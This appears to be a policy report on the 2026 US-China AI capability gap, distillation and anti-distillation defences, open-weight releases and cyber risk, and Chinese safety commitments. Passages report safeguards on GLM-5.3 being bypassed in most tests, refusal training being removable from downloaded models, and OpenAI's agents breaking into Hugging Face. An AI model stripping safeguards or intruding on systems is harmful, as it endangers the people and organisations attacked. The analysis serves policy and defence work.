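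**Training aimed at the tests.** A developer can train a model on problems that resemble well-known benchmarks, which raises its scores more than its general ability. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose to report, V4 Pro matched American models that were about two months old. CAISI, which had fixed its list of tests in advance and included non-public ones, found a lag of eight months. *How far behind are open models* estimated that public benchmarks understate the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two. scaling01 noted that Moonshot's published results put Kimi K3 ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on 12 of 35 benchmarks. But Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465*, saw a brittleness in the model that suggested training aimed at benchmarks. Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic, which competes with Moonshot.

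American companies may also overstate their models' performance. SPAR (2026), an AI safety research programme, found that developers' own scores were on average 5 percentage points higher than independent ones, with no significant difference between the two countries. This bias affects the measured lag only if followers overstate their scores more than leaders do.

Distillation, or training a model on a stronger model's answers, may teach it what the stronger model usually says without the skill to handle unfamiliar problems. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggested this as a reason for Kimi K3's weak results on cyber exploits. This explanation is hard for outsiders to test, and Kimi K3's developer, Moonshot, has rejected the claim that distillation explains the model's performance.

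Changes to the indices can also change the measured gap. Artificial Analysis altered its index in the weeks before Tom's Hardware compared the scores of 65 and 47, and Chinese models did slightly worse on the tests it added. Epoch's scores also shift whenever it adds results and recalculates. Around the end of 2025, it rated Gemini 3 Pro two points above GPT-5.2, but by May 2026 GPT-5.2 was slightly ahead. Two points equal nearly two months of progress at the current pace.

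AISI cautions against drawing conclusions about other skills from its cyber results, and GLM-5.2 was closer to the frontier in cyber than overall. Tom's Hardware nonetheless described the cyber lag of six to seven months that Epoch found as a gap in "intelligence". Epoch did find a similar lag of about seven months on a very different test, in which models reason about photographs of half-built IKEA furniture.

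Testing followers' models under poor conditions makes their lag look longer than it is. Companies that host open-weight models sometimes run them badly, and AISI says it probably underestimated these models slightly because it did not tune its set-up for them. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 scored 5% to 10% lower on mathematics without a prompt that Z.ai recommends. The institutes also switched off some safeguards on the American models to measure their full ability, so for an ordinary user with harmful aims, the gap is smaller than the tests imply.

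In the table, the lag for the American firms is a calculation from Epoch's published scores.

| Follower group | Measure | Lag | Date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-weight models | Epoch index, lenient rule | 3 months | January 2023 to October 2025 | Epoch AI |
| Open-weight models | Epoch index, lenient rule | 4 months (6 on a stricter rule) | January to May 2026 | Epoch AI |
| Chinese models | Epoch index, within one point | 7 months (range 4 to 14) | 2023 to late 2025 | Epoch AI |
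| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Tests in five subject areas | 8 months | May 2026 | CAISI |
| GLM-5.2 | Overall capability | 6 months | July 2026 | CAISI |
| Open-weight models | Cyber tasks and simulated attacks | 4 to 7 months | July 2026 | AISI |
| Open-weight models | Furniture assembly | About 7 months | September 2026 | Epoch AI |
| Open-weight models | Epoch cyber index | 6 to 7 months | October 2026 | Epoch AI |
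| Chinese models | Forecast | Up to 9 months | November 2026 | Tom's Hardware |
| Chinese models | Dozens of tests | 6.5 months | December 2026 | 80,000 Hours |
| Chinese models | Overall estimate | 6 to 7 months | December 2026 | ChinaTalk |
| Anthropic and Meta, behind the leading US firm | Epoch index, on release day | About 2 months | April 2026 | Epoch AI |

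## How followers catch up, and what a slowdown does to the gap

Under Amodei's rule that American companies can slow down by no more than their lead, they could give up about half a year of progress, since Chinese models are six or seven months behind. Amodei also writes that "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, but under his rule the lead is too short to gain that much time. When Qian asked people in Washington how far ahead the US needed to be, nobody had a clear answer.

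If American companies halve their pace, Chinese companies keep theirs, and the followers' speed does not depend on the leaders' speed, a six-month lead shrinks by half a month every month and is gone after a year. But followers make some of their progress by learning from the leaders, and a leader that slows down gives them less to learn. An October article in the Hindustan Times reported that some experts compare China to a water-skier, who may briefly go faster than the boat but never overtakes it.

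### The channels of diffusion

Diffusion is the spread of capability from leaders to followers. ChinaTalk calls the benefit to followers "drafting", after cyclists who save energy by riding close behind another rider.

The most disputed way to catch up is distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. Leaders now improve their models largely by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and learns from its successes. Distillation lets a follower skip much of that trial and error. According to the Hindustan Times, DeepSeek trained a small model on 800,000 examples from its own most powerful model, and the small model's score on a mathematics test rose from 14.6% to 45.8%.

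In February, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through some 24,000 accounts. In testimony to the US Senate, Toner (2026) called this the most detailed of the disclosures by the three leading American companies. By September, Anthropic had attributed more than 180 million messages over five months to five Chinese firms. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, from the American think tank SCSP, cautions that nobody has independently verified such counts, and that converging benchmark scores do not show that distillation caused the convergence. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* judged the impact of the campaigns Anthropic described in February very mixed. The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, a Reuters article based on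 a review of more than 300 Chinese documents, found that distillation had spread from research into industry, but that the technique cannot reproduce a leading model's full capabilities or remove the need for advanced chips.

Followers also learn from what leaders publish and what leaks out in conversation. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* describes a small academic team that came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release and with limited public information. Knowing that something works also helps, because other laboratories will then put effort into it. A slowdown would leave followers fewer new methods to copy, but they could still catch up on existing ones.

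Training data gets cheaper with age. Frontier developers pay a premium for the newest specialised datasets and reinforcement-learning environments (simulated tasks on which a model practises), and vendors often sell the same products more widely some months later for far less. In ChinaTalk's hypothetical example, a laboratory that waits and pays a tenth of the price gets the same training and can spend the savings elsewhere. These products matter more than they used to. Qian cites an estimate that training after the pretraining stage took about 5% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined compute in early 2024 and would take 55% by late 2026.

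Staff movement looks like a smaller channel for knowledge, at least between the US and China. Qian reports that of 100 Chinese-born AI researchers at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still there in 2025, and Chinese laboratories pay roughly an eighth as much. But a few people can carry a lot of knowledge, and the researchers who returned include Moonshot's chief executive, Yang Zhilin.

Chips differ from the other channels because followers can use them whether or not the leaders make progress. 80,000 Hours expects American chips to supply about two-thirds of China's AI computing power by the end of 2027. In 2026, Chinese firms bought more than a million Nvidia graphics cards that fall just under the export limits. One smuggling network moved or tried to move at least $160 million worth of restricted chips. Renting is the largest route. Tencent rents top chips from Oracle, and ByteDance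 uses a cluster in Norway. The US rule of 16 November on rented chips is meant to close this route.

The last channel is theft. Someone who steals a model's weights catches up to that model at once, but does not learn how to build its successor. Slowing down would not protect against theft and, if anything, would give thieves more time to reach the leader's best model.

### The Institute for Progress estimate

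The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, has estimated how much distillation reduces the American lead over Chinese AI companies. According to ChinaTalk, IFP based its estimate on the top American companies having about 16 times as much AI compute as the top Chinese ones, even counting what the Chinese companies rent abroad. IFP inferred from how capabilities have grown with compute that this advantage alone should produce a lead of about 13 months. It then used evidence such as DeepSeek's distillation experiments to estimate that distillation cuts that lead by about 6.5 months.

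80,000 Hours describes the benefit as equivalent to four times as many chips, which shows how the estimate treats compute. Sixteen is four doublings, so if each doubling is worth the same amount of time, it is worth 13 ÷ 4, or 3.25 months. Four times as many chips is two doublings, or 6.5 months. In general:

lead from compute = 3.25 × log₂(compute ratio) months

The remaining 6.5 months are close to the lag that Epoch AI measured, but this match is weaker evidence than it looks. ChinaTalk adds about two months to the public lead to account for models that American companies have not yet released. If the true lead is nine months and compute alone would make it 13, all the channels of diffusion together shorten it by only four months.

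The compute ratio is also open to dispute. Just Security cites Federal Reserve figures from October 2025 that give the US 74% of the world's high-end AI compute and China 14%, a ratio of about 5. Under the formula, that ratio gives a lead of just under eight months, which would leave little for distillation to explain. The national ratio is older than IFP's and includes compute that no frontier laboratory uses, so IFP's is probably the better guide to the leading firms, unless China pools its chips.

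Other writers value compute more highly. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, from November 2025, equated a tenfold advantage with one to two years. If so, 16 times as much compute is worth 14 to 29 months, and followers must be recovering far more of the lead than IFP thinks. Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* similarly argues that completely cutting off chips, models and chipmaking tools would open a lead of years.

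The blog post *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, however, suggests that the compute needed to match an earlier model falls 60-fold a year. At that rate, a company with a sixteenth of the leader's compute could match the leader's current model after about eight months. A critic replied that the result depends on a few models, such as Grok 3, whose developers used enormous amounts of compute to make up for inefficient methods.

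The Hindustan Times quotes Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft as estimating that the gap could almost double without distillation. This agrees with IFP's proportion, although the article starts from a gap of three to six months. Distillation's share of the catching up is better supported than any particular number of months, but there is little evidence for either.

### How long a follower needs to catch a halted leader

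Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, modelled what happens when the leader stops. In the simplest version, G is the gap in capability, a is the speed of the follower's own research, and diffusion closes a fixed share δ of the gap each month:

follower's speed = a + δG

Diffusion is fast when the gap is wide, because there is more to learn. When the leader halts, the follower narrows the gap, learns less each month, and has to rely more on its own research. It catches up after

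T = (1/δ) × ln(1 + u) months, where u = δG/a

u is the ratio of diffusion to the follower's own research at the moment of the halt, so diffusion accounts for u/(1 + u) of the follower's initial progress.

For example, if capability is measured in months of the leader's normal progress, and a follower six months behind has been keeping pace with 80% of its progress coming from diffusion, then a is 0.2 and δ is 0.13. Six months after the leader halts, the follower is still 1.9 months behind and progressing at less than half its earlier speed. It catches up after 12 months, twice its original lag. In the fuller version, computing power grows, better models speed up research, and diffusion supplies 81% of the follower's initial progress.

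However, the 12-month catch-up time is an assumption. Gan took it and the six-month lag from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and then calculated how much diffusion they imply. Any doubt about the 12 months therefore applies equally to the 81%. If the catch-up time stays at 12 months, the simple version gives diffusion a 94% share with a four-month lag and a 58% share with an eight-month lag.

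The model is more useful for showing what would change the catch-up time. All the rows below start from a six-month lag.

| Change to Gan's fuller model | Months to catch a halted leader |
|---|---|
| None | 12.0 |
| Growth of follower's research capacity halved | 13.3 |
| Follower's own research 25% slower | 13.5 |
| Diffusion halved | 14.9 |
| Diffusion share cut to 41%, own research makes up the difference | 7.6 |
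| No diffusion, own research makes up the difference | 6.0 |
| No diffusion, follower has as much compute as the leader | 4.4 |
| Both sides pause for 12 months, then the follower restarts | 8.6 |
| Both sides pause for 24 months, then the follower restarts | 5.7 |

The times in the last two rows are shorter because compute keeps growing during a pause, at an assumed rate of one doubling every six months. The follower restarts with many more chips, while the leader's models have not improved. A lead that is enough for a short halt may therefore be too small for a long one, even if nobody cheats.

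A leader that slows down instead of halting may never lose its lead. If it advances at speed v, the gap in the simple version moves towards (v − a)/δ, where a is the follower's own research speed, so the follower overtakes only if v is less than a. In the fuller version, the leader stays ahead by devoting 0.86% of its compute to research, because on Gan's figures the follower's own research is only 13% as fast as the leader's would be at the same capability and date. That requirement is implausibly small to rely on in practice, and it depends heavily on how weak the follower's research is assumed to be.

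### A compute cut and a release delay

ChinaTalk considers two ways of slowing down: restricting companies' research inputs, such as compute, and making companies hold finished models back for longer before release. The table applies Gan's simple version to both, with the same six-month lag and 80% diffusion share. In the compute case, leaders cut their research compute to a quarter, which halves their pace because Gan assumes that four times as much research compute only doubles it. The release case assumes, for simplicity, that leaders had been releasing each model as soon as it was ready. They then release nothing for six months, and every model after that comes out six months later than it would have. Gaps are in months of the leaders' full-speed progress.

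| Months since the change | Compute cut, followers keep their old speed | Compute cut, followers slow too | Release delay, gap to public models | Release delay, gap to internal models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| 6 | 3.0 | 3.9 | 1.9 | 7.9 |
| 12 | 0 | 3.0 | 4.1 | 10.1 |
| 24 | −6.0 | 2.4 | 5.6 | 11.6 |

The column in which followers keep their old speed applies Amodei's rule, and the leaders lose their six-month lead after a year. If followers slow as the gap closes, the leaders are still 2.4 months ahead after two years, but by then they have given up a full year of progress, about the extra time that Amodei wants. ChinaTalk similarly concludes that restrictions on compute would take away a sizable part of the American lead but probably not all of it.

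IFP's figures are less reassuring. Cutting compute to a quarter is two halvings, which would shorten the lead by 6.5 months, or eliminate it if distillation still helped followers as much as before. Distillation would probably help less, since a follower has little to learn from a model no better than its own, so the remaining lead would probably be between zero and the table's 2.4 months. A fixed cap would be riskier than a one-off cut, because while the leaders' compute stayed flat, each doubling of the followers' compute would shorten the lead by another 3.25 months.

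In Gan's scenario, some domestic rules, such as a ceiling on the monthly chance of catastrophe, make the leader safer but raise the risk to the world. They slow the leader most when models are close to their most dangerous, which lets a less careful follower catch up at that point. A limit on research compute from the start spreads the delay more evenly.

A release delay affects the gap differently because the leaders continue their research while the followers lose access to new models. At first, Chinese models almost catch up with public American ones. The followers then run short of new material to learn from and fall back, while the leaders' internal models pull further ahead. ChinaTalk expects a release delay to preserve the true gap and perhaps widen it. The table shows the gap widening from 6 months to nearly 12, which is close to the most that could happen because the table assumes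 that followers learn only from released models. Staff, suppliers and spies can also pass on what the leaders know about unreleased ones.

After six months, though, China would look nearly level with the US in a comparison of public models. A government that judged the race by public benchmarks might abandon the delay even though the true US lead was growing. A release delay also doesn't slow capabilities, as ChinaTalk points out. It gives time to test a finished model, but the danger from more powerful models inside the companies remains.

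### The anti-distillation measures of autumn 2026

American companies have tried to widen the lead by preventing distillation. Fudan University cites an April report by Bloomberg that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had begun sharing information through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, to detect distillation. By the autumn, according to ChinaTalk, Anthropic and OpenAI were hiding their models' full reasoning and using automated classifiers to flag attempts to extract it. Anthropic also began charging for requests that Claude refuses as suspected distillation.

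Anthropic says early evidence suggests that its measures have cut the data that distillers collect by 90% to 99%. OpenAI says that when testers tried to recover its models' hidden reasoning, their success rate fell from 54% to under 1%. Both figures come from the companies themselves, and Anthropic can count only the collection it detects. The Hindustan Times reported that protection might cost Anthropic 5% to 7% of its revenue. Anthropic expects attackers to find ways around the safeguards.

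Hiding the reasoning also helps least in agentic coding, where a model writes software by taking many actions in turn. A paying customer has to see the code and most of the actions, and a follower can test whether the code works. ChinaTalk thinks Chinese companies have drafted most in this skill. About 13 million of the 16 million exchanges in Anthropic's February disclosure came from a MiniMax campaign that focused on it. IAPS's *AI Distillation Attacks* argues that industry's defences are necessary but not enough without government enforcement.

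Whether these measures make pacing easier depends on how followers respond. In Gan's model, halving diffusion gives a halted leader 14.9 months instead of 12. But if followers keep up their speed by replacing what they lose with their own research, the time falls to as little as six months, and they no longer slow down when the leader does. Some followers may try to do this. In July ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, barred its AI laboratory from distilling other companies' models. AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap* cites a Chinese report that paraphrased him as saying that distillation could keep closing the gap but would hardly let ByteDance surpass its rivals. He acknowledged that the company was falling behind as a result, but ByteDance has other income and can afford to wait. A coalition that wants to slow down might therefore be safer with followers that depend on it.

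### Followers' own research and spare compute

Followers may be better at research than these models assume. More than half of the world's top AI researchers are of Chinese origin, though many work in the US, and AI Under Heaven says Chinese laboratories lead the world in research on model efficiency. ChinaTalk replies that companies with more compute can run more experiments, and that American companies can also copy Chinese innovations. A slowdown that limits the leaders' compute weakens both replies, because the leaders can then run fewer experiments.

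A country that is behind in compute might offset some of its disadvantage by concentrating its chips. IFP's ratio of 16 compares individual companies, and Chinese compute is spread across several. If Beijing put nearly all of it into one project while American companies stayed separate, the leading American company's advantage would be smaller than the national ratio of about 5. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* assumed this kind of pooling, along with poor enforcement of chip controls, and still forecast that the US would keep its lead in compute. That forecast covered the period to 2027 and did not include an American slowdown.

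Leaders that cut their own compute would also leave chips idle, and outsiders would want to rent them. If they could, the coalition's spare capacity would speed up its rivals. Leaders could avoid this by moving the chips to safety research or to serving customers, as Gan's model allows. In November, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* reported that tighter American rules had already left excess capacity in Asian data centres, so a coalition that relied on those rules would need them to stay in force.

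The largest uncertainty is what happens if AI begins to do most AI research. Leaders could then pull away quickly. The Hindustan Times reported that researchers at Chinese laboratories doubt whether companies that rely on distillation would have the infrastructure to follow. But if a follower reached that stage while the leaders were holding back, its research would speed up, and the 13% in Gan's model would be far too low.

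The autumn measures could test some of these numbers. If distillation shortens the Chinese lag by about six months, and the measures work as well as Anthropic claims, the lag should grow by several months during 2027. But the US also restricted rented chips that autumn, so either change could cause a wider gap.

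## Open-weight releases and agreements on deployment

A developer outside an agreement to limit deployment can defeat it by releasing the weights of a single capable model. In April 2026 Anthropic restricted a model with advanced hacking skills to selected users, and by September anyone could download a Chinese model that came close to it.

### What hosting makes possible

When a developer hosts a model, the weights stay on computers it controls and customers send requests to them. The developer can choose who gets an account and ask for proof of identity before unlocking hazardous features. It can run classifiers, programs that sort requests into safe and unsafe, and ban accounts that misuse the model. Agreements on deployment rely on these powers, and publishing the weights removes nearly all of them.

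| Aim of the agreement | Hosted model | Downloaded model |
|---|---|---|
| Keep out dangerous users | Developer checks identity and refuses accounts | Anyone with a copy can use it |
| Notice misuse | Developer monitors requests | Developer sees no requests |
| Block harmful answers | Refusal training and separate classifiers | Refusal training only, which users can reverse |
| Repair a weakness | One update reaches everybody | Old copies stay as they were |
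| Withdraw the model | Developer switches it off | Copies keep circulating |

AISI describes the loss of these options as permanent, and CAISI notes that users who host a model themselves can get around its safeguards, however robust.

When a developer releases a model's weights, some control over its use passes to other companies. Z.ai (called Zhipu AI in China) released GLM-5.3 in 2026 with 753 billion parameters, far too many for an ordinary computer, so most users will rent a server or pay a hosting company to run it. Those companies could screen their customers, but the developer can't make them, and an attacker needs only one company that doesn't. Governments also struggle to control such models. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still work on them, but only at the right chokepoints.

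### Mythos Preview and GLM-5.3

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but did not release it generally, because the model could find complex flaws in software, turn them into components of an attack, and combine those components into a complete attack (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*). To give defenders a head start, Anthropic gave the model to a few major technology companies through Project Glasswing, which IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* calls a differential access programme.

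Everyone involved expected the advantage to be temporary. *Cyber risks sharpen as open-source AI closes gap with frontier models* (Figueiredo, 2026) reports that Andrew Strait, a senior AISI official, said in June that open models might be only five to seven months behind the leaders. Counting from April, they would catch up in September at the earliest. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August and said it would hold back the weights for about two weeks of safety work. The head start was therefore a little under five months from Anthropic's announcement, or more than six from February, when Anthropic already had Mythos.

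How closely GLM-5.3 matched the restricted models depends on the test.

| Test | Tester | GLM-5.3 | Closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym: finding known flaws | Z.ai | 84.5% | Mythos 5 83.8%, GPT-5.6 Sol 83.6% |
| ExploitBench: overall score for attacking hardened software | Z.ai | 54.4% | Mythos 5 78.0%, GPT-5.6 Sol 76.5% |
| ExploitBench: complete exploits | Anthropic | 50 of 410 attempts | Mythos Preview 56 of 410 |
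| Multistage attacks on simulated networks | Irregular, a security firm | 3 of 13 scenarios | 9 of 10 and 12 of 12, in separate tests |

The first two rows come from the newsletter article *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, the third from Kumari (2026), *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*, and the last from Qazinform's *Chinese AI model raises cybersecurity concerns in new tests*. GLM-5.3 had nearly caught up with the model Anthropic restricted in April, at least at building exploits, but it trailed the models released since. It was much weaker at long attacks. Irregular found that memorised code contributed to about 80% of the successful runs it examined in a separate test of finding flaws, so some of the model's apparent skill may be recall.

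Defenders used the time gained from the restriction to look for flaws. Glasswing's participants found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software, according to *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* by Anthropic's Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026). But many flaws remained. When Anthropic's researchers tried GLM-5.3, it found previously unknown vulnerabilities in a browser and combined them into a working exploit, with less than an hour of human attention.

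The restriction did not stop Z.ai from building the capability itself. The company made GLM-5.3 by further training its predecessor on a larger and more varied set of simulated tasks, some of which rewarded the model for finding security flaws. OpenAI's cooperation mattered more to the head start. Its GPT-5.5 made a similar jump in cyber skill in April, and the head start would have lasted weeks if OpenAI had published the weights. A deployment limit can therefore work for a few months with only the leading developers taking part, as long as none of them publishes its weights.

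### Who publishes strong models, and why

Most of the strongest open-weight models come from China, where DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai, Alibaba and Xiaomi publish them. Mistral publishes open-weight models in France, and Meta and Nvidia publish some in the United States.

Customers like the price of open-weight models and the freedom to modify them. *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026) describes a November congressional report on why American companies use Chinese models. The report found that American models can cost up to 30 times as much per token (a piece of text, often part of a word). In August, 60% of American requests on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to different models, went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese. That figure excludes companies that run the models on their own machines. Anysphere, which makes the Cursor coding tool, built its own model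 on top of Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. Airbnb told the congressional investigators that closed models offered "limited flexibility".

A developer can publish weights and still earn money. Z.ai sells subscriptions for $18 to $168 a month and charges for use of the models it hosts, and free weights help attract customers. Nvidia profits because open models spread demand for its chips beyond a handful of leading AI developers, according to The Straits Times' *Jensen Huang’s return to Nvidia brings open-weight AI debate to forefront*.

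Political incentives push in the same direction. The congressional report describes Chinese open models as part of a deliberate strategy to make other countries dependent on China. Their low price is enough to explain why American firms use them, though, so their popularity does not show what Beijing intends. Washington wants American alternatives, and the White House says it strongly supports open weights. Officials have also discussed making companies disclose their use of Chinese models, according to three people quoted in The Straits Times' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*. A disclosure requirement would put pressure on Chinese developers without discouraging open weights in general.

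An agreement that required hosting would therefore remove much of the reason customers choose these developers, and neither government seems inclined to force them to accept one. The developers are more likely to accept commitments that let them publish most of their models.

### Commitments an open-weight developer can keep

The easiest commitment is to test a model before publishing it. The result means little unless the developer tests the model with its refusals removed, because some users will remove them. Z.ai's delay in releasing its weights was a start, and an observer quoted by Baptista and Chen said it was, to the best of his knowledge, the first time a Chinese laboratory had publicly justified such a delay on safety grounds. Z.ai gave selected security partners access during the delay and said that it would reserve the most sensitive cyber functions for verified users. But it can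 only enforce that restriction on the version it hosts. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that the company acknowledged it could not control how people used or modified the published model.

Test results also have to be able to change the release decision. A developer could set a threshold, such as a given success rate at building exploits, and promise to withhold the weights of any model above it. But open-weight developers compete with one another. Z.ai's GLM-5.3 tied with Moonshot's Kimi K3 on the Artificial Analysis index, so if Z.ai alone withheld its model, many customers could switch to Moonshot.

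A longer delay would cost the developer less. Before publishing the weights, it could sell access to a hosted version and use any of the controls in the first table. If Z.ai had waited three more months, the defenders' head start would have grown from nearly five months to nearly eight. The developer would lose only the customers who need to modify the model, and a shared waiting period for all open-weight developers would prevent most of that loss.

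**Filtering training data.** A developer can remove dangerous material before training, so that the model has no hidden knowledge for a user to unlock. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on data filtered to remove text related to biological threats. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of such text, more than ten times as much as models with safeguards added after training, and they did no worse on unrelated tasks. However, they could still use dangerous information that someone supplied, for example through a search tool. The models were also less than a hundredth the size of GLM-5.3, and a much more capable model might work out some of the missing knowledge.

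Filtering training data works better for biology than for hacking, because knowledge about pathogens sits in a fairly narrow body of text that a model can do without, whereas a model that writes and repairs software well has learned much of what it needs to attack software. GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% on ExploitBench, up from its predecessor's 24.4%, and according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, Z.ai had not intended so large an increase. Open-weight developers could at least promise not to reward models in training for breaking into software, though this would make the models somewhat less useful to defenders.

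Safeguards that resist removal would help most, because a developer could then publish any model it liked. Current methods fall far short of this. Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests, while the same attacks failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. AISI thinks no current approach guarantees safety, but that combining several could meaningfully reduce the risk.

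### The dispute over marginal risk

Marginal risk is the harm a release makes possible beyond what people could already do without it. Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, argued in the autumn that this risk was smaller than Anthropic's warnings implied. He wrote that GLM-5.3 had been public for over a month with little public evidence of change. He thought that if Anthropic had accidentally published Mythos in April, there would have been more attacks, but that the increase would have looked like an acceleration rather than a step change.

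"Black October", a run of disclosures of critical flaws in widely used software, followed. On 30 October, in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026), Lambert wrote that he largely stood by his argument but was nervous about it. The disclosures are ambiguous evidence, since some come from defenders who use AI to find and report flaws. Lambert also points out that an exploit is only one of many steps in an attack. Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 to build a web page that could take files from a visitor's computer through a flaw in Firefox, but a criminal would still have to get people to visit the page.

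Saxe, in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, draws the opposite conclusion from the number of steps. He argues that most attackers are not limited by any single task, so an agent that helps with all of them could transform their work even if it is not the best at any. An attacker who runs the model privately also faces no monitoring. On this view, GLM-5.2 was already dangerous in June, well before an open model matched Mythos.

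Much of the disagreement comes from each side comparing a release with different models. GLM-5.3 adds little capability compared with the best closed models. But a criminal who uses a closed model risks a refusal and a ban, so the fairer comparison is with the best model that criminals could already use freely. Even that comparison can mislead if people apply it to one release at a time. On Z.ai's figures for ExploitBench, Kimi K3 scored about 8 points more than GLM-5.2, and GLM-5.3 about 22 more than Kimi K3. Comparing each release only with the one before would miss the full gain of about 30 points that open models made in one summer.

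Open-weight models also help defenders, sometimes when closed models will not. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, guardrails on leading American models blocked Hugging Face from using them to investigate, so it used Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.2 instead. Closed developers could prevent such failures by verifying defenders in advance, but an attack may hit a company that no developer has verified. Z.ai says its models have found more than 2,400 security flaws, over 1,000 of them serious.

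Researchers need weights for some kinds of safety work, including some of AISI's own. Businesses value open weights because nobody can change or withdraw a model they depend on, but that permanence also makes misuse irreversible. If every strong model were available only as a hosted service, a few companies would decide who could use the best tools, as Anthropic did when it chose Glasswing's members.

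The benefits of open weights seem large enough to justify publishing most models. For models with cyber skills, delaying release gives defenders time to fix flaws, and publishing afterwards helps those whom closed developers left out. The case is much weaker for a model that could help someone make a pathogen, since defence is much harder in biology.

### Do safety rules protect closed companies?

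Critics argue that closed developers call for safety rules to exclude cheaper open rivals. China Daily's *Closed-model protection call due to anxiety of competition* (2026) made this accusation in July, after more than two dozen American companies, including Microsoft, Nvidia and Meta, signed a letter supporting open weights and Anthropic did not. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* argues that only large, established companies could afford to comply with the rules Amodei wants, and raises the question of whether open models are the real target.

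The White House accord of September calls for companies to have internal monitoring, a verification team, an outside auditor and a board committee. AI Central, a newsletter, notes that the signatories already had most of this in place. If Congress turned the accord into law, open-weight developers and smaller firms would have to build all of it from scratch. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, has described the companies' safety campaign as a way to lock out competitors.

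Amodei replies that he has never advocated banning open-weight models, and he calls them a public good. He objects that people can misuse them more easily and that nobody can withdraw them. AISI and CAISI, which sell no models, describe the same loss of control, and Z.ai concedes it. The critics also have their own interests, since Nvidia sells the chips and Chinese state media defend Chinese firms.

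Government policy in 2026 has also tended to favour open developers. In August the Trump administration asked makers of the most cyber-capable closed models to submit them voluntarily for testing before release. American open-weight models were exempt, according to *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* (Ramkumar, 2026).

The charge is strongest against rules that require every developer to have committees and auditors, whatever its models can do. A rule that applied only above a measured level of hacking or biological skill, with a public institute running the tests, would cost a small open-weight developer very little until one of its models passed that level. Closed companies would then have an advantage, because they could still sell a model that their open rival could not publish.

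## Chinese developers and their safety commitments

Most Chinese AI developers have not signed the agreements that American and European companies have, but many made similar promises at home in 2024, and the Chinese state regulates what they may offer to the public. Until the autumn of 2026, however, little in those promises or rules concerned catastrophic risk.

### Who has signed what

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The UK government, which co-hosted the summit, said that in extreme cases the companies would not develop or deploy a model if they could not sufficiently reduce its risks. Each also promised to publish a framework explaining how it assesses risks and when it would hold a model back, according to MLex (2025). Zhipu, now called Z.ai, was the only Chinese company among the original 16. MiniMax and 01.AI joined on 7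 February 2025. As of June 2026, no company had joined since, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

Singer (2025), in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*, reports that the organisers approached several other Chinese companies about signing before the summit. He thinks their absence did not necessarily show a lack of interest. He does not name them, so it is unclear which of today's developers were approached but did not sign.

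No Chinese developer belongs to the Frontier Model Forum, and the six companies that signed the White House accord are all American. A Chinese firm would fit badly in either, because the Forum's members use it to share evidence of distillation, which they accuse Chinese companies of practising, and the accord is between the US government and its own industry. Some contact still exists. *Singapore Consensus 2026*, a report on AI safety (Casper and Mindermann, 2026), lists Chris Meserole of the Forum and Zhou Bowen of the Shanghai AI Laboratory on the same steering committee, though the committee's members served as individuals.

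In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies signed the China AI Industry Alliance's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* (2024). They included DeepSeek, Alibaba, Tencent, Huawei, ByteDance's cloud business and the three companies on the Seoul list. Moonshot, which makes Kimi K3, was not among these first signatories and has not signed the Seoul commitments.

### What the promises and rules require

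Singer found the two sets of commitments very similar, with identical wording in places. In both, developers promise to have experts attack a model to find its weaknesses, and to tell the public about the model's limits. The Chinese signatories promise more on data security and also promise to adopt "appropriate safety measures" for open-source projects.

The Seoul commitments centre on thresholds beyond which a company would hold a model back, but the Chinese commitments have no equivalent. They describe tests of reasoning and of performance in fields such as health care, finance and law, but not tests of whether a model would help with weapons or hacking. The signatories' only promise on loss of control is to research "uncontrollable elements" in applications such as AI agents. Singer suggests that red lines may have seemed too restrictive when the government wanted to show that it was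 not overregulating.

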